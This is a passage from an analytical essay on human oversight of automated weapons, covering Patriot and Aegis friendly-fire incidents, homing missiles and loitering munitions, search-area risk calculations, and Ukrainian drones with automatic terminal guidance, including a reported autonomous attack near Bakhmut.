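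The Ministry of Defence also criticized the crew's training, although it considered them fully trained. The Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust Patriot, but had given them little practice at recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

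After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode. Patriot could then not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was a reasonable improvisation, but it meant that making a launcher ready, normally a routine preparation, could now cause Patriot to fire.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted position, found no ballistic missile, and homed on a US Navy F/A-18 that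 happened to be there, killing the pilot.

A person therefore gave the order that caused the launch without deciding to attack anything. A military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a 2004 *Washington Post* story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His account explains the launch more persuasively. The board was right that an abort was technically possible, but the director would have had to realize within seconds that there was no ballistic missile.

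The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, examined the whole campaign. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and the board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

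This ratio makes even very accurate software dangerous. If it mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew that trusted every alarm would usually be right but still shoot down friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks better than the crowded skies over Iraq. It called for more operator control and repairs to IFF, which had also performed poorly in many exercises.

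### Training and vigilance

Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked researchers how crews could be vigilant at the right moment, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, who led the Army's later work on the problem, argues that automation makes the operator's job harder when it matters most.

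He argues that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for rare mistakes, but people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for hours. Long periods without error also make checking seem unnecessary, a form of automation bias. Operators get less practice too, so when something strange happens they are slow to notice it and may not know how to intervene. Highly automated weapons therefore need operators with more expertise, but after 1991 the Army reduced both the experience of Patriot crews and their training.

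The training that remained consisted largely of rote drills to qualify soldiers for the crew rotation. Hawley compares the resulting crews to the software, since neither could cope well with unfamiliar situations. In his view, an Army with a poorly trained crew has, in practice, a fully automated weapon, even with someone at the controls.

Hawley had made much of this argument in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. His account is therefore difficult to dismiss as hindsight. He also reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. His evidence on how much training would be enough is weaker, because he relies on experience and earlier research rather than a comparison of ordinary crews with better-trained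 ones. He admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

Hawley says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, yet he recommends more expertise as one of the remedies. These views are in some tension, but they are compatible if training reduces mistakes without eliminating them. In that case, a force that puts a supervisor beside an automatic weapon should still expect some wrongful launches and limit where it uses the automatic mode.

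After 2003, the Army added oversight to Patriot's engagement procedures and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. As of 2017, however, it had not substantially lengthened training, and its personnel practices still moved soldiers out of these jobs before they became proficient. Hawley adds that Patriot had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could be abused in the same way unless the directive's training requirements are demanding.

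### USS Vincennes: accurate data, wrong conclusion

Requiring a person to authorize the launch does not prevent these errors either. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers authorized the missiles himself.

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The flight lasted seven minutes, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the plane. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate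 data.

One crew member reported an IFF signal of a type that Iranian F-14s used, but the airliner was not sending it. The operator had aimed the interrogator at the area around Bandar Abbas and had to move it manually to follow the flight, so it may have picked up another aircraft. An officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat information center challenged the F-14 label. Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although it had been climbing and was above 13,000 feet. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

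Crowe argued that these mistakes were probably not decisive. Even without the F-14 label, he reasoned, Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker because it was flying toward the ship, had not answered repeated radio warnings and had taken off during a battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he needed to rule out an attack. This reasoning left the airliner to show that it was harmless. It is a strong defense of a captain who feared for his ship, but it does little to justify such a procedure in waters beneath busy civilian air routes. Crowe was also defending his own service, and he assigned Iran the principal responsibility.

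Operator error doesn't fully explain the Vincennes disaster or the Patriot shootdowns. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in acquisition and software development contributed to both. Crowe's own recommendations support this for Aegis, whose accurate data was of limited use if a captain couldn't find and interpret it in time. He wanted the Navy to consider showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending," and to separate vital information from the rest so that officers wouldn't have to look back and forth between displays.

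### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

In December 2025, the Navy published its investigation of a more recent case. In December 2024, after hours of missile and drone attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship missiles and fired two missiles at them. The first destroyed a jet after its crew ejected. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), which draws on the investigation, reports that the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

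Gettysburg's IFF and the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had both failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. The shift in the combat information center changed as the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. A radar plane was overhead and might have given them a better picture, but its radar was also having problems.

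The supervisors were also slow to intervene. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, Seck writes. Both missiles had launched within about a minute. A veto would have been useful only before launch or during the few seconds a missile was in flight.

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent," whereas Crowe had defended Rogers. They acknowledged that defective equipment and a struggling crew had left the captain with a poor grasp of the situation, but concluded that he could have understood and reduced both problems beforehand. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, according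 to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Officials found that the IFF software problem extended well beyond this ship.

Another friendly-fire incident followed in March 2026, when three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses," but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If so, the incident is further evidence that aircraft are hard to identify in a crowded sky, but it provides little evidence about automatic weapons.

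### Setting the rules before the attack

Air defense commanders can make some of the judgment about when to fire in advance by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons free," crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits them to targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" allows them to fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. A commander can set a different status for each kind of threat, such as weapons free for ballistic missiles and weapons tight for aircraft.

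The choice of rule determines what a crew may do when it is unsure of an aircraft's identity. An aircraft with a broken transponder is in much more danger under weapons free, because the crew may fire on it when it doesn't respond. Weapons tight protects it better, but the crew needs time to establish that a target is hostile, and the crew in the earlier calculation had only 10 seconds for the whole decision. A commander who knows that no friendly or civilian aircraft will enter a stretch of airspace for the next hour can reasonably choose weapons free there. To make that judgment, the commander needs flight schedules, safe return routes and reliable communications, several of which were missing or inadequate in 2003.

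Even under a strict weapons control status, crews can still fire in self-defense. In Iraq, Patriot was assigned to engage only ballistic missiles and, in self-defense, anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but the Tornado crew died because the software classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The commander's restriction on shooting at aircraft therefore protected them only if the system classified them correctly.

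After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire even in self-defense and required specific approval for each engagement. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. The restriction made friendly aircraft safer, but Hawley points out that such approval often takes too long against a ballistic missile, and that the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

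### Whether the model extends to other weapons

Supporters of autonomous weapons can cite decades of experience with these systems, which does show that a force can use automatic fire lawfully and effectively. The evidence is most convincing for a ship in open water, where a small object flying low and fast toward the hull is almost certainly a missile, hesitation could kill hundreds of people, and an operator on board can switch the gun off minutes later.

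Patriot's history is the best evidence against extending the model freely. When engineers moved its control logic from the edge of space to airspace full of friendly planes, it became much less reliable, even though the principle of human supervision stayed the same. Moving from air defense to hunting targets on the ground is an even bigger change. Speed and direction reveal little about whether a truck is military, civilians don't carry IFF transponders, and a weapon may have to search for an hour among people the commander never considered.

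The argument from urgency is also weaker for attacks on ground targets. A crew that wrongly holds fire against an incoming missile may lose the ship, whereas an attacker who wrongly spares a truck has usually lost only an opportunity and can look again. Some ground targets do threaten troops immediately, but the time limits of missile defense can't by themselves justify automatic attacks elsewhere.

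ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and wants officials to certify the weapon's design before awarding a contract. Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode supports this, since crews had to improvise with launcher settings to get a second look. But the Army later changed its procedures and the Navy rewrote parts of Aegis, so weapons already in service can be improved, though slowly and often after an accident.

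Defensive weapons in crowded places fall between the two settings. A counter-drone gun beside an airport must fire quickly, but airliners and police helicopters share its airspace. Its commander could confine automatic fire to a low, narrow sector that no aircraft uses and require a person to approve every other shot, though some drones might get through as a result.

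## Missiles and loitering munitions that find the target after launch

A crew that switches a ship's gun to automatic stays beside it and can switch it off, but whoever fires a homing missile usually cannot stop it after launch. Some of these missiles have not found their target when they are fired. They fly toward it, turn on a seeker along the way and lock on to something that matches.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz 2015) describes an early example, the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew found an enemy ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 meters, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of a propeller. The microphones could not distinguish the enemy ship's propeller from any other, so the crew relied on their aim to put the right ship in front of the torpedo.

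### The test for semi-autonomous missiles

The Department of Defense applies the same reasoning to modern missiles. It counts a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the forces using it follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the targets the operator chose are in the seeker's "acquisition basket" when the seeker switches on. The basket is the space in which the seeker can pick up a target.

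A fighter pilot might fire at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot identifies it from radar data, its height and speed, and the lack of a friendly transponder signal. The missile flies to a point in the sky and starts searching for a target, with no data on the aircraft the pilot selected. Its search is limited to that aircraft only if the pilot times and aims the launch so that nothing else is there.

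Because the test concerns procedures, the same missile could pass when a pilot fires it at a lone ship but fail when fired down a busy strait. The test also sets no minimum probability, so procedures that raise the probability to only 60 percent arguably satisfy the wording if they are the best available, though a sensible commander might refuse to fire. Finally, the test covers only the moment when the seeker switches on. That is reasonable for a missile that strikes seconds later, but it leaves out most of the search for a weapon that searches for hours.

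### HARM: a short flight toward a radar

The US High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), which entered service in 1985, homes on the signals of air defense radars. It has three modes, and what the crew know when they fire depends on which one they use (Parsch, 2002, *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*).

In "target of opportunity" mode, the seeker detects a radar while the missile is still on the aircraft, and the crew fire if they identify the signal as a threat. This is the clearest case of a person selecting the target. In "pre-briefed" mode, the crew fire toward a known radar that may be out of the seeker's range, and the missile locks on when it gets close enough. If the radar has gone silent by then, the missile destroys itself. *HARM Missile*, an extract from a US Navy training manual, describes this mode slightly more broadly, as one for "known or expected targets,"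 and firing at a radar that the crew only expect to find is closer to a search.

"Self-protect" mode is the hardest to classify. The aircraft's warning receiver detects hostile radars, and according to Parsch, a computer then chooses which to attack and launches the missile. If the crew must confirm each target, this mode is semi-autonomous. If they only switch the mode on, they do not seem to have selected a target.

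The seeker identifies a radar by matching the characteristics of its signal. Technicians at a depot had to tune each seeker on the earliest HARMs to likely threats, so targets were partly chosen there, well before the flight. Later versions have software that can be reprogrammed at short notice.

If the radar that a HARM missile has locked onto shuts down, the missile continues on inertial navigation, which is less accurate. An enemy crew that turns off its radar to save itself can therefore increase the danger to people nearby. Parsch reports that this often prevented the use of HARM in the 1999 Kosovo campaign, because a missile that drifted after losing the signal might hit a nearby school or hospital. Commanders had to make that judgment before launch because nobody can recall the missile afterward.

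Planners using the missile's successor set zones before the flight where it may land and zones it must avoid, according to Larratt (2009), *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM)*, a briefing by the manufacturer's program director. In an August 2008 test, a radar shut down near civilian structures, and the missile hit the air defense unit and left the structures alone. This result is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's account of one shot on a test range. The new missile also has a second seeker that can find objects giving off no signal, such as the vehicle from which a crew controls the radar, so it can strike more kinds of targets even though planners can limit more tightly where it strikes.

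### Harpy: the same target, but a search

Israel's Harpy also destroys radars, but it is a loitering munition. Its operator sends it to an area, where it flies a search pattern and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. The operator knows the area and the class of radar, but may not know whether any such radar is there. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* explains that the longer flight time allowed such weapons to look for known and unknown missile sites. Scharre and Horowitz classify the operator as out of the loop because nobody can monitor Harpy's choice of target or stop the attack.

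Scharre and Horowitz compare HARM and Harpy by flight time, since a loitering munition's seeker may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. A HARM with a range of 90 kilometers and a speed of 1,200 kilometers per hour is airborne for about four and a half minutes. Harpy can cover 500 kilometers at 185 kilometers per hour, so it can stay up for 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long. Parsch gives HARM a longer range and a higher speed, but its flight time is much the same.

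They therefore argue that a pilot has to know of a specific radar before firing a HARM, because a missile with so little time to search would otherwise probably find nothing and be wasted. Harpy is useful without that knowledge. The argument is convincing for an expensive missile fired at one radar, but weaker where a force has missiles to spare or fires at places where it only expects a radar to appear.

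US policy would class Harpy as autonomous for a more direct reason. Its operator chooses only a type of radar, which is no more a discrete group of targets than a model of tank is. Because the operator has not selected any particular radars, even perfect procedures could not keep unselected targets out of the seeker's view. An army could still send a Harpy against one known radar in an empty desert, and that attack would look much like a HARM attack.

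Some critics reply that any homing missile "selects" its target once its seeker locks on. Scharre and Horowitz answer that autonomous weapons would then be more than 70 years old and the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing." That would make the broader definition inconvenient, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. Their better argument is that the operator makes a different decision when firing a homing missile than when using an autonomous weapon. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and Horowitz's office later revised it, so the paper and the policy are not independent authorities on which weapons count as autonomous.

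In 2015, Harpy was the only operational loitering munition that Scharre and Horowitz could find. Many more are in service now, and some send video to an operator who picks the target and can abort the dive. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions*, Watts and Bode warn that public information about autonomy in these weapons can be vague and even contradictory, and that the rules of engagement for their use are uncertain. A brochure can show that a munition is able to attack by itself without showing whether an army allows it to be used that way.

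### LRASM and Brimstone

The US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, attacks warships hundreds of kilometers away. Before launch, planners give it a target and an approximate position, which may come from a satellite or an aircraft. On the way, it detects ships' radar signals and steers around defenses. Near the end, it compares an infrared image with stored data on the target. A data link can update it in flight, but Lockheed Martin built it to finish the attack without the link, so operators can't rely on being able to call it off. The Pentagon treats it as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target.

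That choice has to remain valid throughout a long flight. The missile's published range is more than 200 nautical miles, or 370 kilometers. At an assumed 900 kilometers per hour, it would cover that distance in about 25 minutes. In that time, a ship moving at 30 knots can travel almost 23 kilometers in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,600 square kilometers. An updated position for the ship halfway through the flight would cut that area to about 400 square kilometers.

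Other ships may well be in the circle, so aim alone cannot single out the target as it did for the submarine crew. The missile must recognize the chosen ship among the others. Scharre and Horowitz accept this kind of recognition as semi-autonomous as long as the software only finds targets that a person has already picked. The reasoning is sound, but whether the missile hits the ship the operator chose then depends on how well the software can tell a destroyer from a tanker, and the details of that ability are secret. The United States once had a more open-ended weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which Scharre and Horowitz count as a loitering munition. It was retired in the 1990s.

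Britain's Brimstone works at much shorter range. The Royal Air Force wanted it for attacks on columns of tanks and brought it into service in 2005. With the original version, the pilot knew that enemy armor was in a certain area and set where the missile could begin to search. Its radar seeker compared echoes with stored patterns for armored vehicles, and the missile destroyed itself if it found no such vehicle. Which tank each missile hit hardly mattered, as long as all the armor in the area was hostile. Such a column would fit the US idea of a discrete group.

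In Afghanistan there were few tank columns and many civilians, and British rules of engagement required closer control. The manufacturer, MBDA, added a laser seeker so that a person could mark a single vehicle. If something went wrong, that person could move the laser to steer the missile away while it could still maneuver. British forces could still use the radar mode where it was suitable.

| Weapon | What the operator knows at launch | What the seeker matches | Can anyone call it off? |
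|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A radar's position or its signal, depending on the mode | Radar signals | No |
| Harpy | An area and a class of radar | Radar signals | No |
| LRASM | A chosen ship and its last reported position | Radar signals and an infrared image | Perhaps, while the data link works |
| Brimstone, radar mode | An area that contains enemy armor | Radar echoes from armored vehicles | No |
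| Brimstone, laser mode | A particular vehicle | Reflected laser light | Yes, until shortly before impact |

### How area changes the odds

A rough calculation helps to show why the size of the search matters so much. Suppose that objects which match the seeker's profile, but which nobody means to attack, lie at random with an average density of ρ per square kilometer. An area of A square kilometers contains ρA of them on average. If we divide it into n small patches, each has a chance of about ρA/n of holding such an object. The chance that every patch is empty is (1 − ρA/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ρA) as the patches shrink. The chance of at least one unintended match is therefore:

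P = 1 − e^(−ρA)

With one such object per 100 square kilometers, ρ is 0.01.

| Search area | Chance of at least one unintended match |
|---|---|
| 1 square km | 1% |
| 10 square km | 10% |
| 100 square km | 63% |
| 1,000 square km | Over 99.9% |

A planner can also start with an acceptable risk and calculate the search area it allows, A = −ln(1 − P)/ρ. At this density, a 5 percent limit allows a search of about 5 square kilometers. If engineers narrow the target profile so that only a tenth as many unintended objects match, the same limit allows about 51. A Harpy that spent 300 of its 500 kilometers searching a strip 2 kilometers wide would cover 600 square kilometers. To stay within 5 percent, it would have to search an area with no more than one unintended match per 11,700 square kilometers or so. Some stretches of ocean or desert might meet that condition, but few inhabited places would.

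The formula gives the chance that a wrong object is in the search area, which is higher than the chance that the weapon hits it, because the seeker may find the right one first. The formula can also understate the danger near ports and airports, where civilian radars cluster, if ρ is an average for a whole province. In a war, nobody knows ρ very well. For these reasons, the formula is better for comparing two plans than for predicting the result of either.

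### How time changes them

The longer a weapon searches, the more the scene can change after the operator's decision. Suppose that unintended matches also wander into the area at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. Over a search of T hours, the chance that at least one is there at some point becomes:

P = 1 − e^(−(ρA + λT))

If one new object arrives in the same 10-square-kilometer area every five hours on average, λ is 0.2 per hour. The chance is about 11 percent for a search that lasts a HARM's whole flight, barely more than at the start. If the search lasts for Harpy's 2.7 hours, the chance is about 47 percent. The operator could have made the same decision on the same evidence in both cases.

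In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues regard time as a critical factor in unpredictability because civilians may enter the area and soldiers may surrender while the weapon is still searching. Longer range has a similar effect. Parsch reports that a newer version of the HARM family roughly doubles the range to 300 kilometers, so at a similar speed it could fly for about twice as long after its crew decided to fire.

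### Limits that carry a decision forward

An operator who cannot intervene after launch can still limit what the weapon can do by setting constraints beforehand. A small search area, a short search time and a narrow target type each reduce the number of possible outcomes the operator has not considered, so the judgment made before launch still applies at impact.

Boulanin and colleagues ask that users have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in the place where they use it. They divide the ways to achieve this into controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings and human supervision. Controls on the weapon include the limits above and fail-safes, such as a missile that destroys itself when it leaves its area. Controls on the surroundings include a navy declaring an exclusion zone and keeping merchant ships out of it, which lowers ρ directly. Human supervision is the kind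 that a Phalanx crew provides, though for a weapon in flight it needs a communications link.

They expect most situations to need all three, but the mix can vary. A weapon that flies for hours needs a narrower target profile and a tighter area than one that flies for minutes. An enemy may jam the link, so planners who rely on supervision have to set the other limits on the assumption that it might fail. Supervision matters more while the weapon is armed and searching than while it is on its way, so a force that can keep a link open for only part of the flight should try to have it during the search.

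They accept that weapons that attack only objects may not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls make the user sufficiently sure that civilians are not at risk. They are stricter about weapons that attack people. A soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and limiting the area or time in which a weapon operates does not enable its seeker to detect this.

Two of their conditions keep this from permitting people to launch a weapon and give it no further attention. First, decisions made early, such as an engineer's choice of what goes into a target library, cannot replace control by the people who carry out the particular attack. Second, a technical profile is not enough by itself, because the law protects people and objects according to what they are doing, which can change while their heat, shape or radar signal stays the same. For example, a narrow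 profile for a truck would match it equally well whether it carried shells or refugees.

### The radar on the hospital

The calculation includes cases where the seeker finds the wrong object, but omits cases where it finds the right object in the wrong place. In Horowitz's hospital example, the seeker finds the radar that the pilot selected, so a semi-autonomous weapon can pass the seeker test and still kill patients.

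In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz replies that earlier weapons were far worse. Air forces in the Second World War bombed whole areas, and an attack on one compound would have taken a couple of dozen aircraft and tens of thousands of pounds of bombs. Scharre and Horowitz similarly argued in 2015 that guided weapons give people more control over force, since a crew can hit one building or even one floor. They added that some human rights groups have suggested it could be a war crime to drop unguided bombs on a city when guided ones are available.

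The accuracy of homing missiles is a good argument against banning them and leaving armies with unguided bombs. It is a much weaker defense of a particular shot at a particular radar, because the pilot now has other options, such as using a missile with avoidance zones, using a weapon that a person guides by laser, or waiting. Better accuracy also doesn't establish what is under the radar. Somebody has to find that out before launch, and an avoidance zone will protect a hospital only if the hospital is on the planners' map.

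## Ukraine's drones with automatic terminal guidance

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that carries a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches live video and, unlike the crew of a homing missile, tries to steer the weapon by hand until it hits the target. In Ukraine, Russian jamming often breaks the radio link just before impact. Engineers have responded with terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch after the pilot has locked onto a target.

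### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A jammer drowns out a pilot's commands by broadcasting powerful radio noise on the frequencies the drone uses. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, describes two kinds of Russian jammers in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 meters, and larger ones disrupt much wider areas. The portable jammers cut the link during the drone's final approach, when the pilot most needs to steer precisely.

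Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's link to the drone, and Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with its drones. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, according to CSIS. A truck moving at 64 kilometers per hour travels 36 to 53 meters in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has already left.

An army can instead try to protect the link with radios that switch frequencies, relay drones, or a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, though Horowitz asked Schneider what happens if somebody cuts the cable. Software on the drone needs no link, so jamming gives an army a reason to automate the last stretch of the flight even if its commanders would prefer to leave the pilot in control. An FPV pilot may have plenty of time to decide, unlike a ship's crew under missile attack, but no way to send a command.

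### From lock to impact

Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used targeting systems for FPV drones. Before a mission, the pilot enters a PIN code so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting functions. The pilot then flies toward the front while watching video that includes an enlarged picture in one corner and a reading of how badly jamming is affecting the signal.

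If the link starts to fail on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. Nobody has selected a target yet, and the pilot resumes the search when the video returns.

Suppose the pilot then finds an army truck. After confirming it by eye, the pilot switches on the lock, and the software flies the drone into the truck. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections, such as aiming for the thinnest armor if the target is a tank. If the link drops, the drone continues without these corrections.

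A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law draws a red square around the chosen vehicle. One algorithm tracks the vehicle from frame to frame, another controls the flight, and a neural network updates the vehicle's outline as it moves. None of this software evaluates whether to attack the vehicle. The pilot makes that judgment before locking on, and can reverse it afterward only if the link lasts long enough to steer the drone away.

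How long the drone flies after the lock depends mainly on its distance from the target. CSIS reports that target recognition once worked from about 300 meters, and by 2025 from an average of 1 kilometer in combat or 2 kilometers in ideal conditions. The table's figures are based on assumed speeds of 100 kilometers per hour for the drone and 5 for a person walking.

| Distance at lock | Time to impact | How far a person can walk in that time |
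|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 seconds | 15 m |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 50 m |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 100 m |

The pilot may be able to watch for much of the 36 seconds. If a jammer on the truck reaches 300 meters, a drone that locks at 1 kilometer flies for about 25 seconds with a working link and 11 without one. A longer lock distance can give the pilot more time to notice a mistake and, if the system allows it, break off the attack. If a hill blocks the signal or the jamming covers a wide area, the drone may fly unsupervised for the whole 36 seconds.

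In that time, the soldiers might climb out with their hands up, or a family's car might stop beside the truck. The drone would continue because its software tracks the truck's appearance, which neither event changes. The software might also lose the truck behind smoke or switch to a similar one nearby. Once the link is gone, the pilot can't fulfill the legal duty to cancel the attack. If the link drops only in the last 11 seconds, the danger is about the same as with an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either.

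### Hit rates and the cost of a module

Most of the published figures on terminal guidance come from people who use it or sell it.

| Figure | Value | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Success of most FPV missions | 10–15% | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Success of highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | The same operators |
| Success with autonomous navigation | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | CSIS, in a study based on interviews |
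| Price of a guidance module | $50–100 | CSIS, in its account of The Fourth Law |
| Accuracy of ZIR, another module | About 90 centimeters | CSIS, in its account of the manufacturer |

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, similarly reports that AI raised FPV accuracy from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. His starting figure matches the CSIS study's figure for skilled pilots, so his report may not be independent evidence.

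The rate of 70 to 80 percent deserves some caution. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but its own figures imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. It also says that one or two drones now often do the work of eight or nine, which suggests that it is counting successes per launch. A drone succeeds only if it reaches a target that the pilot can lock onto and then hits it, so the two probabilities multiply:

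success per launch = P(lock) × P(hit after lock)

Terminal guidance mainly improves the second factor. Even if 95 percent of locked drones hit, 79 percent of all launches would have to end in a lock to produce an overall rate of 75 percent. That would be difficult for cheap drones in bad weather and heavy jamming, though cruise mode would help. If only half of launches reached a lock, the overall rate would be under 48 percent. The study also uses a loose definition of a hit. Operators expect the drone to strike a tank or trench within a "reasonable impact radius," but not necessarily at its weakest point.

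An army doesn't need to believe the highest figures to buy the module. Let C be the price of a drone, m the price of the module, and p₀ and p₁ the success rates without and with it. The cost per success falls if (C + m)/p₁ < C/p₀, which means that:

p₁/p₀ > 1 + m/C

Assuming a drone costs $500, a $100 guidance module pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a fifth, for example from 15 to 18 percent. At the reported success rates, the cost per success would fall from about $3,300 to $800. The economic case for automating the last stretch of flight is therefore strong even if those rates are badly inflated.

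Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a January summary of a New York Times report, describes growing front-line use of drones that finish an attack without a person. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reported in October that use was still increasing and that jamming may be losing its effect. Hit rates for 2026 are unconfirmed. A 2026 Bloomberg report said AI-guided Ukrainian drones could strike up to 150 kilometers behind the front, but they may need to be much closer to a target to lock onto it.

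Automatic guidance also shortens training. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Hawley thought Patriot's automation called for more expertise, but the drone modules mainly remove difficult manual flying, so shorter flight training is reasonable. Pilots still have to tell an army truck from a farmer's, however, and they learn very little about that in a day spent on the controls.

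### The test near Bakhmut

Engineers can let recognition software select the target, so that a pilot no longer has to lock onto it. CSIS reports that ZIR's software can already identify tanks, artillery, trucks and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans, and that its makers want drones to search a specified zone without communications. The Fourth Law has a five-step plan to develop similar drones, which a pilot would only launch and direct to a point marked on a map.

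One Ukrainian manufacturer says a military unit has already tried this in combat. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy described the test at a press event organized by a Ukrainian embassy. New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

*Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, summarizes Kokhanovskyy's account of an attack near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometers in around ten minutes, then switched to a mode called "Terminator," in which they were to search a set area and attack whatever their software recognized. Operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later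 flew over the area, and he said the result was a couple of soldiers and one truck.

If this account is accurate, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons under the US definition, and people probably died without anyone selecting them as targets. Unlike Harpy, which attacks only radars, the quadcopters could attack people.

The evidence for the attack is thin. Nobody has published video of it or other direct proof, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. Holovne v Ukraini's *Без оператора і без зв'язку* reports that Kokhanovskyy was not there and that he says a Ukrainian unit carried out the test. His present company, Aero Center, had no connection with the test, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*. The date is also vague. Kokhanovskyy places the test during a counteroffensive, and Ukraine's best-known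 one around Bakhmut was in 2023.

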